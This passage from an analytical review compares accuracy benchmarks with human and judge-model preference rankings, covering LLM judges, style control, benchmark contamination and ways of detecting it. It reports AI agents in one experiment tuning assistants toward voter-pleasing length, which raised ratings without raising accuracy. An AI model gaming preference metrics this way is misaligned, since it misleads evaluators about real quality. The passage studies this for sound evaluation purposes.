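Remeli and Hardt used more varied models and had other language models judge the answers. They took five benchmarks, removed any answer options, and had each model write its answers. A judge then chose between two models' answers to the same question without seeing an answer key. Remeli and Hardt computed Bradley-Terry ratings from these choices to get a preference ranking, which they compared with the accuracy ranking on the original benchmark. The table gives the results for their main judge, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI.

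| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Kendall's tau | Inverted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 492 | 0.88 | 6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 1,318 | 0.85 | 7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 13 | 4,583 | 0.85 | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 126 | 0.82 | 9% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 500 | 0.56 | 20–22% |

The abstract reports a Spearman correlation above 0.9 without naming an exception, but this can be true for only four of the five benchmarks. The exception is SimpleQA, for which the paper reports that 20% of model pairs are inverted and also gives a Kendall's tau of 0.56, which corresponds to 22%. With 11 models, even 20% limits Spearman's rho to about 0.87.

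The judge, gpt-oss-20b, could answer only 4.9% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. With OpenAI's stronger o3 as the judge, which answered 59.3%, tau rose to 0.82. With two other weak judges, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3 27B, it was only 0.16 and 0.24. Still, gpt-oss-20b did better by comparing answers than by marking each one separately as right or wrong, again without a key, which inverted 38% of the pairs. Comparing answers therefore partly compensates for a judge's lack of knowledge, but a weak judge can still produce a poor ranking.

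The agreement on the other benchmarks is surprising because in about 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't favor either one. When Remeli and Hardt used only these pairs, the rankings still agreed with accuracy at an average tau of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs.

Part of the explanation is a fault called echo, in which a model continues past its final answer, repeating a sentence or inventing another question and answering it. On BIG-Bench Hard, this happened in none of GPT-4o's answers but in 98% of those from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Less accurate models echo more, so a judge that penalizes echo will tend to favor the more accurate model even when both answer correctly.

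Remeli and Hardt tested whether echo changes the judge's choice. They took 500 pairs of answers without echo and added three more copies of the question and answer to one answer in each pair. The judge, this time o3, had originally picked the first answer 65% of the time. That share fell to 29% when the first answer had the echo and rose to 81% when the second had it. Among the 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The judge seems to have relied on echo only when it couldn't choose by correctness.

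Some of the agreement therefore depends on a fault that happens to be more common in weak models. A developer could win more votes in these pairs by training a model to stop on time, without making it any more accurate. Correcting the ratings for length, formatting, and a judge's preference for models from its own company changed the rankings only slightly.

The study measures preference only in a narrow sense. The judge is told that the answers may be wrong and asked to choose the one it is more confident "answers the question correctly". It is therefore still judging correctness, but without an answer key. The study does not cover cases where a user prefers the less accurate reply because it is clearer or kinder.

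Remeli and Hardt left out models within one percentage point of each other, which also makes the rankings more likely to agree. When they repeated the analysis without this rule on GSM8K, where it had removed the largest share of models, the number of models rose from 27 to 41 and tau fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. They did not repeat this test on the other four benchmarks. They also note that they did not study open-ended conversation, where no answer key exists, or models trained specifically to win comparisons.

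### Ten assistants built from one model

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which human voters judged open-ended conversations. Ten AI agents, each running on a different company's model, had six days to turn the same pretrained NVIDIA model into a chat assistant, using training data and methods they chose themselves. People at a conference and online then asked their own questions, read replies from two anonymous assistants and voted for the better one. The ratings are based on 795 votes.

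The table shows how well rankings on several benchmarks agree with the ranking by human rating. Huang and colleagues calculated most of these correlations, and the ones for MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA follow from their published scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Spearman's rho with human rating |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Replies to real users' requests, marked by a judge model | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Replies to difficult chat prompts, compared by a judge model | 0.85 |
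| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions | 0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 0.26 |
| SuperGPQA | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 0.24 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics, written answers | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics, written answers | −0.30 |

With ten models, any correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance, so the last four rows show no reliable relation. The two chat benchmarks had the highest correlations, which is unsurprising because they also use a judge to assess whole replies to open requests.

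GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are both multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the gap between their correlations with the voters' ranking is due to two assistants. GPQA's scorer accepted only answers that ended with a line in a fixed format. The assistant trained by StepFun's Step 5 Preview left this line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%. The one trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 left it out of 1,335 and scored 10.3%. Voters also ranked these two near the bottom, so their formatting failures raised GPQA's correlation. On MMLU-Pro, the Muse-trained assistant ranked first, with 70.9%.

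Without these two assistants, rho is 0.64 for GPQA and 0.62 for MMLU-Pro, so rankings on the two tests match the voters' ranking about equally well. Rho drops to −0.10 for SuperGPQA, but the eight remaining assistants all score between 28% and 34% on a sample of 2,000 questions, and several scores are too close to rank reliably. The published 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that GPQA scores are unusually closely related to human preferences.

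Long written reasoning can also help an assistant on one measure and hurt it on the other. The Muse-trained assistant, whose agent trained it to reason this way, solved 66.7% of the AIME problems, while the next best solved 20%, but it came ninth of ten in the human ranking. The voting site hid the reasoning from users and limited the length of replies. In 8.6% of the assistant's replies, the reasoning used up the whole limit, and the site had to ask for a final answer. AIME is also a poor guide to the order of the weaker assistants, because three of them solved none of its 30 problems.

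### Longer answers and the votes they win

The longer reply won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other reply, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. An assistant's typical reply length had a rank correlation of 0.78 with its rating, higher than that of any multiple-choice benchmark.

To correct for the effect of style on preferences, Huang and colleagues used style control, which adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula. If a long reply full of bullet points beats a short plain one, the formula attributes part of the win to style and the rest to the model. The correction narrowed the spread among the ten assistants from 365 points to 208.

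Length and formatting explain part of the differences between the assistants' human ratings, but correcting for them did not bring the voters' ranking closer to the overall benchmark ranking. Huang and colleagues summarized each assistant's results on 12 benchmarks as the share of the gap between the untrained model and NVIDIA's own assistant that it closed. This share correlated with the human ratings at 0.73 before the correction and 0.72 after.

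Style control can also overcorrect. A long reply may have won because it answered the question more fully, and the formula can't separate fuller answers from padding. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically wrote only 61 tokens, and more than a fifth of its replies were shorter than 150 characters. It ranked last with and without the correction, so brevity alone may not explain its low rank.

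In a second stage, the agents received the votes on their own assistants and had three more days to train them. The DeepSeek agent lengthened its assistant's typical reply to 508 tokens. Even after style control, that assistant gained 172 rating points relative to NVIDIA's assistant, but it closed only another 4% of the benchmark gap. The Step-trained assistant gained 98 points without writing longer replies. Across all ten assistants, improvements in human ratings were unrelated to improvements on benchmarks (rho of −0.19), and the correlation between human ratings and benchmark scores fell from 0.72 to 0.30.

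Chance may account for some of this fall, because Stage 2 used new voters and new questions, and the ratings were close together. But the fall is also consistent with how several agents used their record of what people liked and disliked to change how their assistants replied. A team that trains on user votes should not expect its model's accuracy to rise at the same rate as its ratings.

### Equal ratings, different strengths

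Two models can also earn nearly the same preference rating for different reasons. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) scored 60 models on 44 tasks and used factor analysis to reduce the results to eight underlying skills. Two of the models had quite different skill profiles but similar Chatbot Arena ratings, 1322 and 1316. By the Bradley-Terry formula, voters would split about 51 to 49 between them.

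For the 13 models that also had Arena ratings, the average score over all tasks had a rank correlation of about 0.86 with the rating. The average of the eight skills correlated at 0.73. One task, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, reached 0.97, but with 44 tasks and only 13 models, the highest correlation would be partly due to luck.

General language understanding and specialist knowledge were associated with high ratings, while exact precision and graduate-level reasoning were only weakly related to them. A skill that combines avoiding bias with judging whether one sentence follows from another was associated with lower ratings, and MMLU's highest loading, 0.64, is on this skill. This doesn't mean that a high MMLU score lowers a model's rating, since MMLU also depends on other skills and the names given to the skills are only summaries.

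Maimon and colleagues think voters reward fluency, brevity and apparent confidence over qualities that take effort to check. A preference for brevity is hard to reconcile with *RSI Arena*, where longer replies won most votes. Voters plausibly do overlook hard-to-check qualities, because few would work through a graduate-level derivation before choosing. But they may also rarely ask for graduate-level reasoning, and Maimon and colleagues explain the weak results on long documents in a similar way.

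### Why the correlations differ

Schaeffer and colleagues kept the training method nearly constant and varied the models' size, which changes how much knowledge a model has. Huang and colleagues started every assistant from the same pretrained model and varied the later training, which affects a model's replies more than its knowledge. The high correlations in the first study and the low ones for knowledge tests in the second are therefore about what one would expect. Someone choosing between products from different companies is comparing models that differ in both ways.

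The range of ability matters as well. Remeli and Hardt started from a list that runs from Qwen3-0.6B to Claude Opus 4, and such large differences in knowledge are hard for a judge to miss. If two measures have a correlation of r across a wide range of models, and a second group has only a fraction u of the original spread in accuracy, the expected correlation in that group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

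provided that the relation is a straight line and the scatter around it stays the same. With r = 0.9 and a third of the spread, r′ is 0.57. This effect would help explain why the dialogue games agreed less well with GPQA Diamond among the five leading models than among all eight.

A wide range doesn't guarantee close agreement, however. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) covers 106 models from Arena and uses a judge model to score their replies. The models' average scores correlate at 0.66 with an index of seven benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Differences between models account for only 9% of the variation in individual reply scores, so one good or bad reply is weak evidence of a model's average quality.

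The prompts differ too. Every question in Remeli and Hardt's study has a correct answer. In *RSI Arena*, about a quarter of the questions that could be sorted by topic were about facts or mathematics. Most of the others asked for things such as analysis, explanations, advice or writing, for which several replies can be equally correct.

Changing how multiple-choice answers are scored can also bring the results closer to Arena votes for some kinds of prompts. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares ordinary accuracy with a scheme that lets a model keep answering until it finds the right option. The second scheme often predicts Arena rankings better, and its advantage is larger for technical prompts than for creative writing. Users with technical questions may value a model's ability to recover from a mistake.

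The instructions to the judge may matter as much as the prompts. Remeli and Hardt asked which answer was more likely to be correct, while voters in *RSI Arena* chose the better answer. A judge model asked to choose the better reply may also disagree with people. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), rankings made by a judge model agree with Arena's human ranking at an average tau of 0.48, so about 26% of pairs are inverted. Even if a judge model's rankings closely match accuracy, people's rankings may not.

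None of these studies had the same judge compare the same replies under both instructions, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the instructions alone. When accuracy and preference rank two models in opposite orders, an evaluator can easily test this by having one judge compare the same replies twice, first for which is better and then for which is more likely to be correct. If the winner changes, the criterion matters for that pair. If the same model wins both times, the evaluator should check the prompts, the answer format and the judge's own knowledge before concluding that users care about something other than correctness.

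## Checking whether training on test questions caused the disagreement

The questions and answers of popular benchmarks are public, so they can end up in a model's training data. A model trained on the tank question and its answer can pick B from memory, but it can't have memorized an answer to the interactor's piston question, which was written after training. This contamination should therefore raise multiple-choice accuracy without improving conversation, and that can produce rank inversions.

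### Three versions of one model

Yu and colleagues tested this by contaminating a model on purpose. They turned the pretrained Llama 2 7B into a chat model in three ways. They trained the clean version only on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. They also trained the other two on the ARC-Challenge test questions and answers, one through extra pretraining before the chat training and the other during fine-tuning, when a model learns from prompts paired with desired replies.

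| | Clean | Test data in fine-tuning | Test data in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | 52.8 | 69.8 | 76.8 |
| KIEval, overall | 66.3 | 56.1 | 51.2 |
| Judged accuracy | 61.7 | 52.8 | 50.8 |
| Logic | 62.1 | 52.3 | 49.9 |
| Relevance | 84.4 | 72.8 | 65.6 |
| Coherence | 69.2 | 60.2 | 54.5 |
| Conciseness | 70.6 | 57.7 | 49.0 |

The two measures rank the three versions in opposite orders. The pretraining version gained 24 points in accuracy, or 45% of the clean score, and the fine-tuning version gained 17 points, or 32%. Both gains are far too large to be due to chance, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Yu and colleagues describe the gain as over 45%, which fits only the pretraining version.

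Even the pretraining version got 23% of the questions wrong, although it had trained on the answers. A score well below 100% therefore doesn't rule out contamination.

### Why the conversations got worse

Conciseness fell most in both contaminated versions (by 12.9 and 21.6 points), followed by relevance (11.6 and 18.8). Judged accuracy fell least (8.9 and 10.9). The contaminated models tended to go off topic or repeat the same false statement, and the judge ended their conversations earlier.

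Memorizing answers explains why conversation didn't improve, but not why a model would start to ramble. More likely, the extra training damaged the model in general, since Yu and colleagues updated all of its parameters and went through the training data four times. They measured the model's loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability that the model gives to each token. A higher loss means that the model predicts the text less well. The contaminated versions were worse than the clean one at predicting new questions of the kind they had trained on. On ARC-Challenge's separate training questions, which none of the versions had been given, the loss was 3.12 for the clean version and 4.05 and 3.88 for the contaminated ones.

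The clean version also had four passes over its data, so the number of passes alone can't be the cause. A fourth version, trained on a similar number of ARC-Challenge's training questions instead of its test questions, would have shown whether short exam questions make conversation worse even when nothing leaks. Without it, the experiment shows that leaked questions can raise accuracy by 17 to 24 points with no benefit to conversation, but not that the leak itself makes conversation worse. The experiment also covers only one small model and one benchmark. In a commercial model, test questions would be a tiny part of the training text, so both the harm to conversation and the gain in accuracy would probably be smaller.

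### Contaminating a conversational test

Training on test questions can also raise scores on conversational tests with fixed prompts. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a clean chat model on 80 samples, made up of MT-Bench prompts and GPT-4's replies to them. Its MT-Bench score rose from 3.96 to 5.75, while its accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly changed (52.35% and 52.25%). That gain would have moved it from last place among the seven models compared earlier to above Yi-6B (4.86) and MPT-7B (5.42). GPT-4 was also the judge, so part of the gain may have come from learning GPT-4's style.

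The same model's KIEval score fell from 62.6 to 57.5. This drop isn't strong evidence that the training did harm, because KIEval scores vary by a few points between tests of nominally the same model. The clean model scored 66.3 in the first experiment and 62.6 in this one, and the official chat version of Llama 2 7B has two published KIEval scores on ARC-Challenge, 74.4 and 77.9. But the training clearly didn't raise the KIEval score, although it did raise the MT-Bench score.

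KIEval is harder to contaminate because the interactor writes new questions for each candidate. A developer could still train a model on many dialogues with the same interactor, and Yu and colleagues didn't test how much that would raise the model's score.

### Models below the line

An evaluator usually can't retrain a model to find out how leaked test questions would affect its scores. Yu and colleagues suggest plotting conversation scores against accuracy for several models and drawing a regression line, the straight line that best fits the points. A model far below the line converses worse than expected from its accuracy, which may be a sign that it was trained on test questions.

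For ARC-Challenge, the line through the six models other than Yi-6B is

predicted KIEval score = 37.6 + 0.636 × accuracy

Yi-6B's accuracy of 79.0% predicts a score of 87.8, but its actual score is 76.8, 11 points lower. The next table shows this calculation for all five benchmarks, each using a line fitted to the other six models' published scores.

| Benchmark | Yi-6B's accuracy (%) | Predicted KIEval score | Actual KIEval score | Difference |
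|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.7 | 91.0 | 83.8 | −7.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.0 | 87.8 | 76.8 | −11.0 |
| MMLU | 61.9 | 92.9 | 86.5 | −6.4 |
| HellaSwag | 73.7 | 83.7 | 68.7 | −15.0 |
| C-Eval | 71.5 | 108.6 | 55.6 | −53.0 |

The C-Eval prediction is impossible because it exceeds 100, the top of the scale. No other model came near Yi-6B's accuracy on C-Eval, so the line is unreliable there. The C-Eval gap is therefore the least informative in the table, even though it is the most striking.

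The other four differences are all in the same direction, but a line fitted to only six models gives rough predictions. On ARC-Challenge, the 95% prediction interval for the score of a seventh model with Yi-6B's accuracy is about 76 to 100, and Yi-6B is just inside it. Yi-6B is also inside the corresponding interval on the other three English benchmarks. The two deliberately contaminated models are 26 and 35 points below the ARC-Challenge line, and their clean counterpart is 5 points below it.

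Some of the models that define the line may be contaminated. *ConStat* (2024) tests for contamination by comparing a model's score on a benchmark with its scores on reference benchmarks, such as reworded versions of the same questions or new questions on the same task. It reports very high levels of contamination in the pretrained Mistral 7B and high levels in the chat version of Llama 2 70B. Both families are among the six that define the line. If most models in a comparison were trained on the test questions, the line shifts with them and none of them stands out.

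### Other explanations for Yi-6B

*ConStat* also reports very high contamination in Yi-34B, a larger model from the same developer. That makes contamination in Yi-6B more plausible, but the two models may not have been trained on the same data.

Weak chat training could produce a similar gap. The experiment's clean model and Meta's official chat model both started from Llama 2 7B, but the official model scored 11.6 points higher in conversation (77.9 against 66.3). It was also 5 points more accurate on ARC-Challenge, which would explain about 3 of the 11.6 points, based on the regression line. The remaining 8 or so points are not much less than Yi-6B's 11-point shortfall on the same conversation benchmark.

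Yi-6B also did badly on chat tests that don't start from benchmark questions. It had the lowest MT-Bench score of the seven models, even below MPT-7B, which had the lowest accuracy on all five benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of a reference model, it came second to last with 54.5%. Leaked multiple-choice questions could explain high accuracy, but not why Yi-6B scored below MPT-7B on MT-Bench. Poor chat training is probably at least part of the reason.

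Language may contribute to the disagreement on C-Eval. Yi-6B comes from a Chinese company, and more Chinese training text would help it with Chinese exam questions. It ranked only third on KIEval for those topics, but the instructions for the interactor, candidate and judge were all in English, which may have reduced that advantage. Language can't explain the differences on the four English benchmarks.

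Contamination is therefore still a reasonable suspicion, but the scores don't establish it. So the higher correlations without Yi-6B aren't necessarily the correlations for uncontaminated models.

### Why fine-tuning leaves fewer traces

A developer with access to the training data can check more directly by searching it for the test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks by searching for identical passages and near-duplicates and by assessing whether two tasks mean the same thing. Assessing meaning matters because a paraphrased test question can leak the answer without sharing a long passage with the original.

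Outsiders usually have only the model, so they look for text that it predicts suspiciously well. Yu and colleagues tried two such methods on their three versions. The first compares the loss on the test questions with the loss on similar questions that didn't leak. The second, Min-K% Prob, uses only the least probable tokens of each question, since a memorized text should contain few very improbable tokens. The AUC measures its success as the probability that a random leaked question gets a more suspicious score than a random question that didn't leak. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

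| | Loss on training questions | Loss on test questions | AUC of Min-K% Prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.12 | 3.10 | 0.53 |
| Test data in fine-tuning | 4.05 | 3.95 | 0.54 |
| Test data in pretraining | 3.88 | 2.02 | 0.89 |

Both methods found the leak in pretraining and missed the one in fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues think this is because pretraining teaches a model to predict every token of a text, including the question, while fine-tuning usually trains it only on the reply. The reply to a multiple-choice question may be a single letter.

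Suppose a question has 60 tokens and its answer has one, and fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct letter from 25% to 99%. The loss on that letter falls by 1.38, but the average loss over all 61 tokens falls by only 0.02, which is too little to notice. Min-K% Prob does no better, because the least probable tokens are nearly all in the question, which the model never learned to predict.

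Test questions can also leak into reinforcement learning, a later phase of training that rewards a model for good answers. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced what it describes as the first benchmark for detecting this. The benchmark mixes half of the problems from two mathematics competitions into a much larger training set, then tests whether a detector can identify which problems the model trained on. *LaRA* (2026) looks for traces of leaked questions in the model's activations, layer by layer. It compares 30 problems from a model's known training data with 30 from a 2026 competition, so a detector could do well partly by recognizing that the problems come from different sources.

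### Familiarity without a leak

A model can also be well prepared for a test without seeing any of its questions. Developers may include other multiple-choice questions in the training data, or choose training text that resembles a benchmark. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a small program scores web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, and the model trains on the highest-scoring 10% of the text.

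Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compared 56 pretrained models and found that, with equal pretraining compute, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, which shrank both leads to half a point.

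Newer models' lead depended on the form of the question. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, they had no clear lead when the method compared the probabilities of the options' text. When the same questions listed lettered options, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. On MMLU, their lead disappeared when the letters were removed. If newer models had simply memorized the questions, they should have led in both forms. More likely, they had become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

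The same comparison could help explain Yi-6B's results, since skill at picking letters would also raise multiple-choice accuracy more than conversational quality. An evaluator could test Yi-6B and Llama 2 7B on ARC-Challenge with and without lettered options. If Yi-6B's 23-point lead mostly disappeared without the letters, familiarity with the format would be the likely cause. If the lead remained, either real knowledge or memorized answers could explain it.

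### Giving every model the same preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, made equal preparation a general method. Before testing each model on a benchmark, they fine-tuned it on that benchmark's training questions, which are separate from its test questions. They did this for 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple choice, and 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters, then checked how well the rankings from different benchmarks agreed.

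The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of inverted model pairs fell from about 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Putting five solved examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, raised the average to 0.61. Yu and colleagues also used five examples, so KIEval's accuracy scores reflect some of this preparation.

The rankings converged much less among similar models. Tau rose only from 0.34 to 0.42 for models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, and from 0.25 to 0.30 for the seven Yi models. Differences in size again account for much of the overall agreement, so the method would help a buyer less when choosing among models of about the same size.

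Yi-6B's chat version came 27th of the 61 models on a summary of the prepared scores. Every other model with at least 6 billion parameters ranked higher, except the pretrained Yi-6B and two much older Pythia models. Its potential is therefore unremarkable for its size, but most of those higher-ranked models had more pretraining. The study doesn't include any of the other six models from the KIEval comparison, so it can't show whether Yi-6B would keep its lead over Llama 2 7B.

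Equal preparation corrects for familiarity with a task, but it doesn't erase memorized answers. It measures what a model can do after adaptation, while a buyer may want to use the model as it is, so Zhang and colleagues recommend equal preparation alongside ordinary testing.

None of the 24 benchmarks measures conversational quality. Zhang and colleagues left out CoQA, in which a model answers a series of questions about a passage, and most other tests that require written answers, mainly because they take too much computation. They also dropped MuTual, in which a model picks the next line of a dialogue, because too many models failed to improve with training. The convergence is therefore between tests of correctness, and it doesn't show that rankings by accuracy and by conversational quality would also converge.

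### A version without training data

Many benchmarks have no suitable training questions. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, avoid needing them by using two rounds of reinforcement learning. In the first, the model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. In the second, it answers each of the benchmark's own questions 32 times and is rewarded for matching its most common answer, without ever being given the real one.

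Training on the test questions is meant as a remedy for contamination, but it could cause overfitting. Wang and Heckel checked for this by training models on half of a mathematics benchmark and testing them on the other half. Accuracy on the two halves was nearly the same.

The rank correlation between GSM8K, which requires written answers, and MathQA, which is multiple choice, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Rankings from two answer formats can therefore agree closely once every model has had the same practice, at least within school mathematics. In a test with one small model, the method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning on a training set.

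The effect on individual comparisons can be large. Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra training in reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the original in published mathematics results. Most of that lead disappeared once all the models had the same preparation, although a version trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead.

The first round is essential on unfamiliar tasks. Without it, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its replies on a medical benchmark, because an answer given every time always wins the majority vote. The benchmark can either give the model the complete case or require it to request examinations and test results. Wang and Heckel tested only the complete-case form, so their experiments don't include conversation either. Majority voting would be hard to use in conversation, because good replies to an open question rarely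 match word for word.

A simpler way to prepare models equally for conversation is to give their pretrained versions the same chat training. Yu and colleagues suggest doing this before running KIEval, but apart from the contamination experiments, they tested models with their developers' own chat training. An evaluator could train the pretrained versions of Yi-6B and Llama 2 7B on the same ShareGPT conversations and compare them again. If Yi-6B then scored higher on HellaSwag topics, where it had trailed, its original chat training would be the likely cause of the reversed ranking. If it still trailed despite its much higher accuracy, contamination or familiarity with the format would become more likely explanations.

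## Checking whether the judge caused the disagreement

Contamination distorts multiple-choice scores. Conversational scores depend on a judge, and a judge that favors one model's style could rank it above another model whose conversations are equally good. An evaluator can test for this by changing the judge, the judge's task or the replies, and checking whether the ranking changes.

### The same candidates with another judge

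Yu and colleagues repeated part of their KIEval test with a second judge, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. It scored conversations about ARC-Challenge questions under the same instructions as GPT-4, which remained the interactor. The table shows one candidate's lead over another, in points out of 100, according to each judge.

| | GPT-3.5 over Llama 2 70B, GPT-4 judging | The same, Claude 3 judging | Llama 2 70B over Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 judging | The same, Claude 3 judging |
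|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged accuracy | 12.7 | 0.3 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Logic | 11.9 | 0.1 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Relevance | 6.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Coherence | 10.8 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| Conciseness | 21.7 | 14.4 | 3.9 | −0.6 |
| Overall | 11.4 | 2.3 | 9.7 | 5.4 |

The three candidates kept their overall order, but GPT-3.5's lead over Llama 2 70B shrank from 11.4 points to 2.3. Most of the remaining lead came from conciseness, where the two Llama models also changed places, though only by 0.6 points.

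With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-3.5 scored well above Llama 2 70B, and Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that multiple-choice benchmarks understate how much better GPT-3.5 is. With Claude 3 as the judge, the two models are almost level in judged accuracy (98.6 and 98.3), much as they are in multiple-choice accuracy on the same benchmark (82.3% and 80.4%).

Claude 3 may have been too lenient to separate the two models, since both scores are within two points of the maximum. GPT-4 may also have favored GPT-3.5, which comes from the same company. The scores fit either explanation, and people would have to check the replies for factual errors to decide between them.

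Judges often differ greatly in leniency. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models classify 600 answers as right or wrong. Switching the judge changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and more detailed instructions lowered it by 28.9 points, while the judges' accuracy rarely changed much. A judge that is equally lenient to every candidate doesn't change their order, but it pushes good models' scores toward the top of the scale, where small differences decide the ranking.

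Yu and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between the two judges. It is calculated across 18 average scores, six for each of the three candidates, rather than between two rankings of the models. Recomputing it this way gives exactly the published value. Both judges gave higher marks for relevance than for conciseness, for example, which raises the correlation even if they disagree about which model is better.

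The published comparison also contains no rank inversion, since multiple-choice accuracy and both judges put the three candidates in the same order. KIEval's three inverted pairs on ARC-Challenge are all among Yi-6B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, and the comparison includes none of these pairs. It therefore shows that the size of a gap can depend heavily on the judge, but it does not show whether the inversions depend on the judge.

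The second judge should come from a different developer. Anand repeated the study of judges with five open models. After a correction for how each judge used the scale, judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. Three versions of GPT-4 would therefore be a much weaker check than three judges from different families.

### One judge, three conversational rankings

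Yu and colleagues also ran the seven candidates on two other chat tests, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The same version of GPT-4 judged all three tests, so differences between their rankings come from the prompts, the instructions and the form of the comparison.

| Model | Rank by accuracy | Rank by KIEval | AlpacaEval (% of comparisons won) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 1 | 4 | 54.5 | 4.86 |
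| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 1 | 81.7 | 8.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3 | 2 | 92.7 | 6.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 5 | 65.5 | 6.84 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5 | 3 | 81.1 | 6.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6 | 6 | 71.4 | 6.27 |
| MPT-7B | 7 | 7 | 43.4 | 5.42 |

AlpacaEval ranks Llama 2 70B first, and MT-Bench ranks Yi-6B last. Between KIEval and MT-Bench, the squared rank differences are 9 for Yi-6B, 4 for Mistral 7B and 1 each for Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 7B and MPT-7B. These sum to 16, so rho is 1 − 96/336 = 0.71, the same as between KIEval and multiple-choice accuracy. The same calculation gives the other values of rho.

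| Measures compared | Spearman's rho | Inverted pairs (of 21) | Rho without Yi-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIEval and accuracy | 0.71 | 4 | 0.94 |
| KIEval and MT-Bench | 0.71 | 4 | 0.94 |
| KIEval and AlpacaEval | 0.82 | 4 | 0.89 |
| AlpacaEval and MT-Bench | 0.82 | 4 | 0.77 |
| AlpacaEval and accuracy | 0.32 | 8 | 0.77 |
| MT-Bench and accuracy | 0.25 | 6 | 1.00 |

KIEval and accuracy disagree on the order of 4 of the 21 pairs of models. Any two of the conversational tests also disagree on 4 pairs, so the disagreement between KIEval and accuracy is no larger than one would expect from swapping one conversational test for another.

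Seven models are too few to show which measures agree best. The approximate 95% interval for a rho of 0.25 is −0.6 to 0.85, so two equally related pairs of measures could easily give values as far apart as 0.25 and 0.71. Leaving out one model, Yi-6B, raises the correlation between MT-Bench and accuracy from 0.25 to 1.00.

The table is more useful for checking particular pairs. All three chat tests rank Yi-6B below GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B and Llama 2 13B, so those three inversions don't depend on KIEval's interactor or its scoring form. They could still depend on GPT-4, which judged all three tests. The evidence for the fourth inversion is weaker, because MT-Bench ranks Mistral 7B above Llama 2 13B, as accuracy does, while AlpacaEval and KIEval rank it below.

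AlpacaEval's ranking also depends on the anchor, the reference model that every candidate is compared with. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* tests 22 anchors on 750 chat prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's tau with Arena's human ranking was 0.58 for the best anchor and 0.32 for the worst, OpenAI's o3. The strongest model made a poor anchor because it beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the other models compare. A very weak anchor causes a similar problem because candidates beat it on most prompts. In Yu and colleagues' test, Llama 2 70B won 92.7% of its comparisons, which left few prompts that could show whether another model was better.

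### Length and formatting

Length may also help explain Llama 2 70B's first place on AlpacaEval. The model scores low on conciseness in KIEval, and people and judge models often pick the longer of two replies, as *RSI Arena*'s voters did. A long answer can therefore raise a model's score in one conversational test and lower it in another.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the operators of Chatbot Arena, gives the formula for style control, the correction that Huang and colleagues used. With length as the only style feature, it is

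P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γz))

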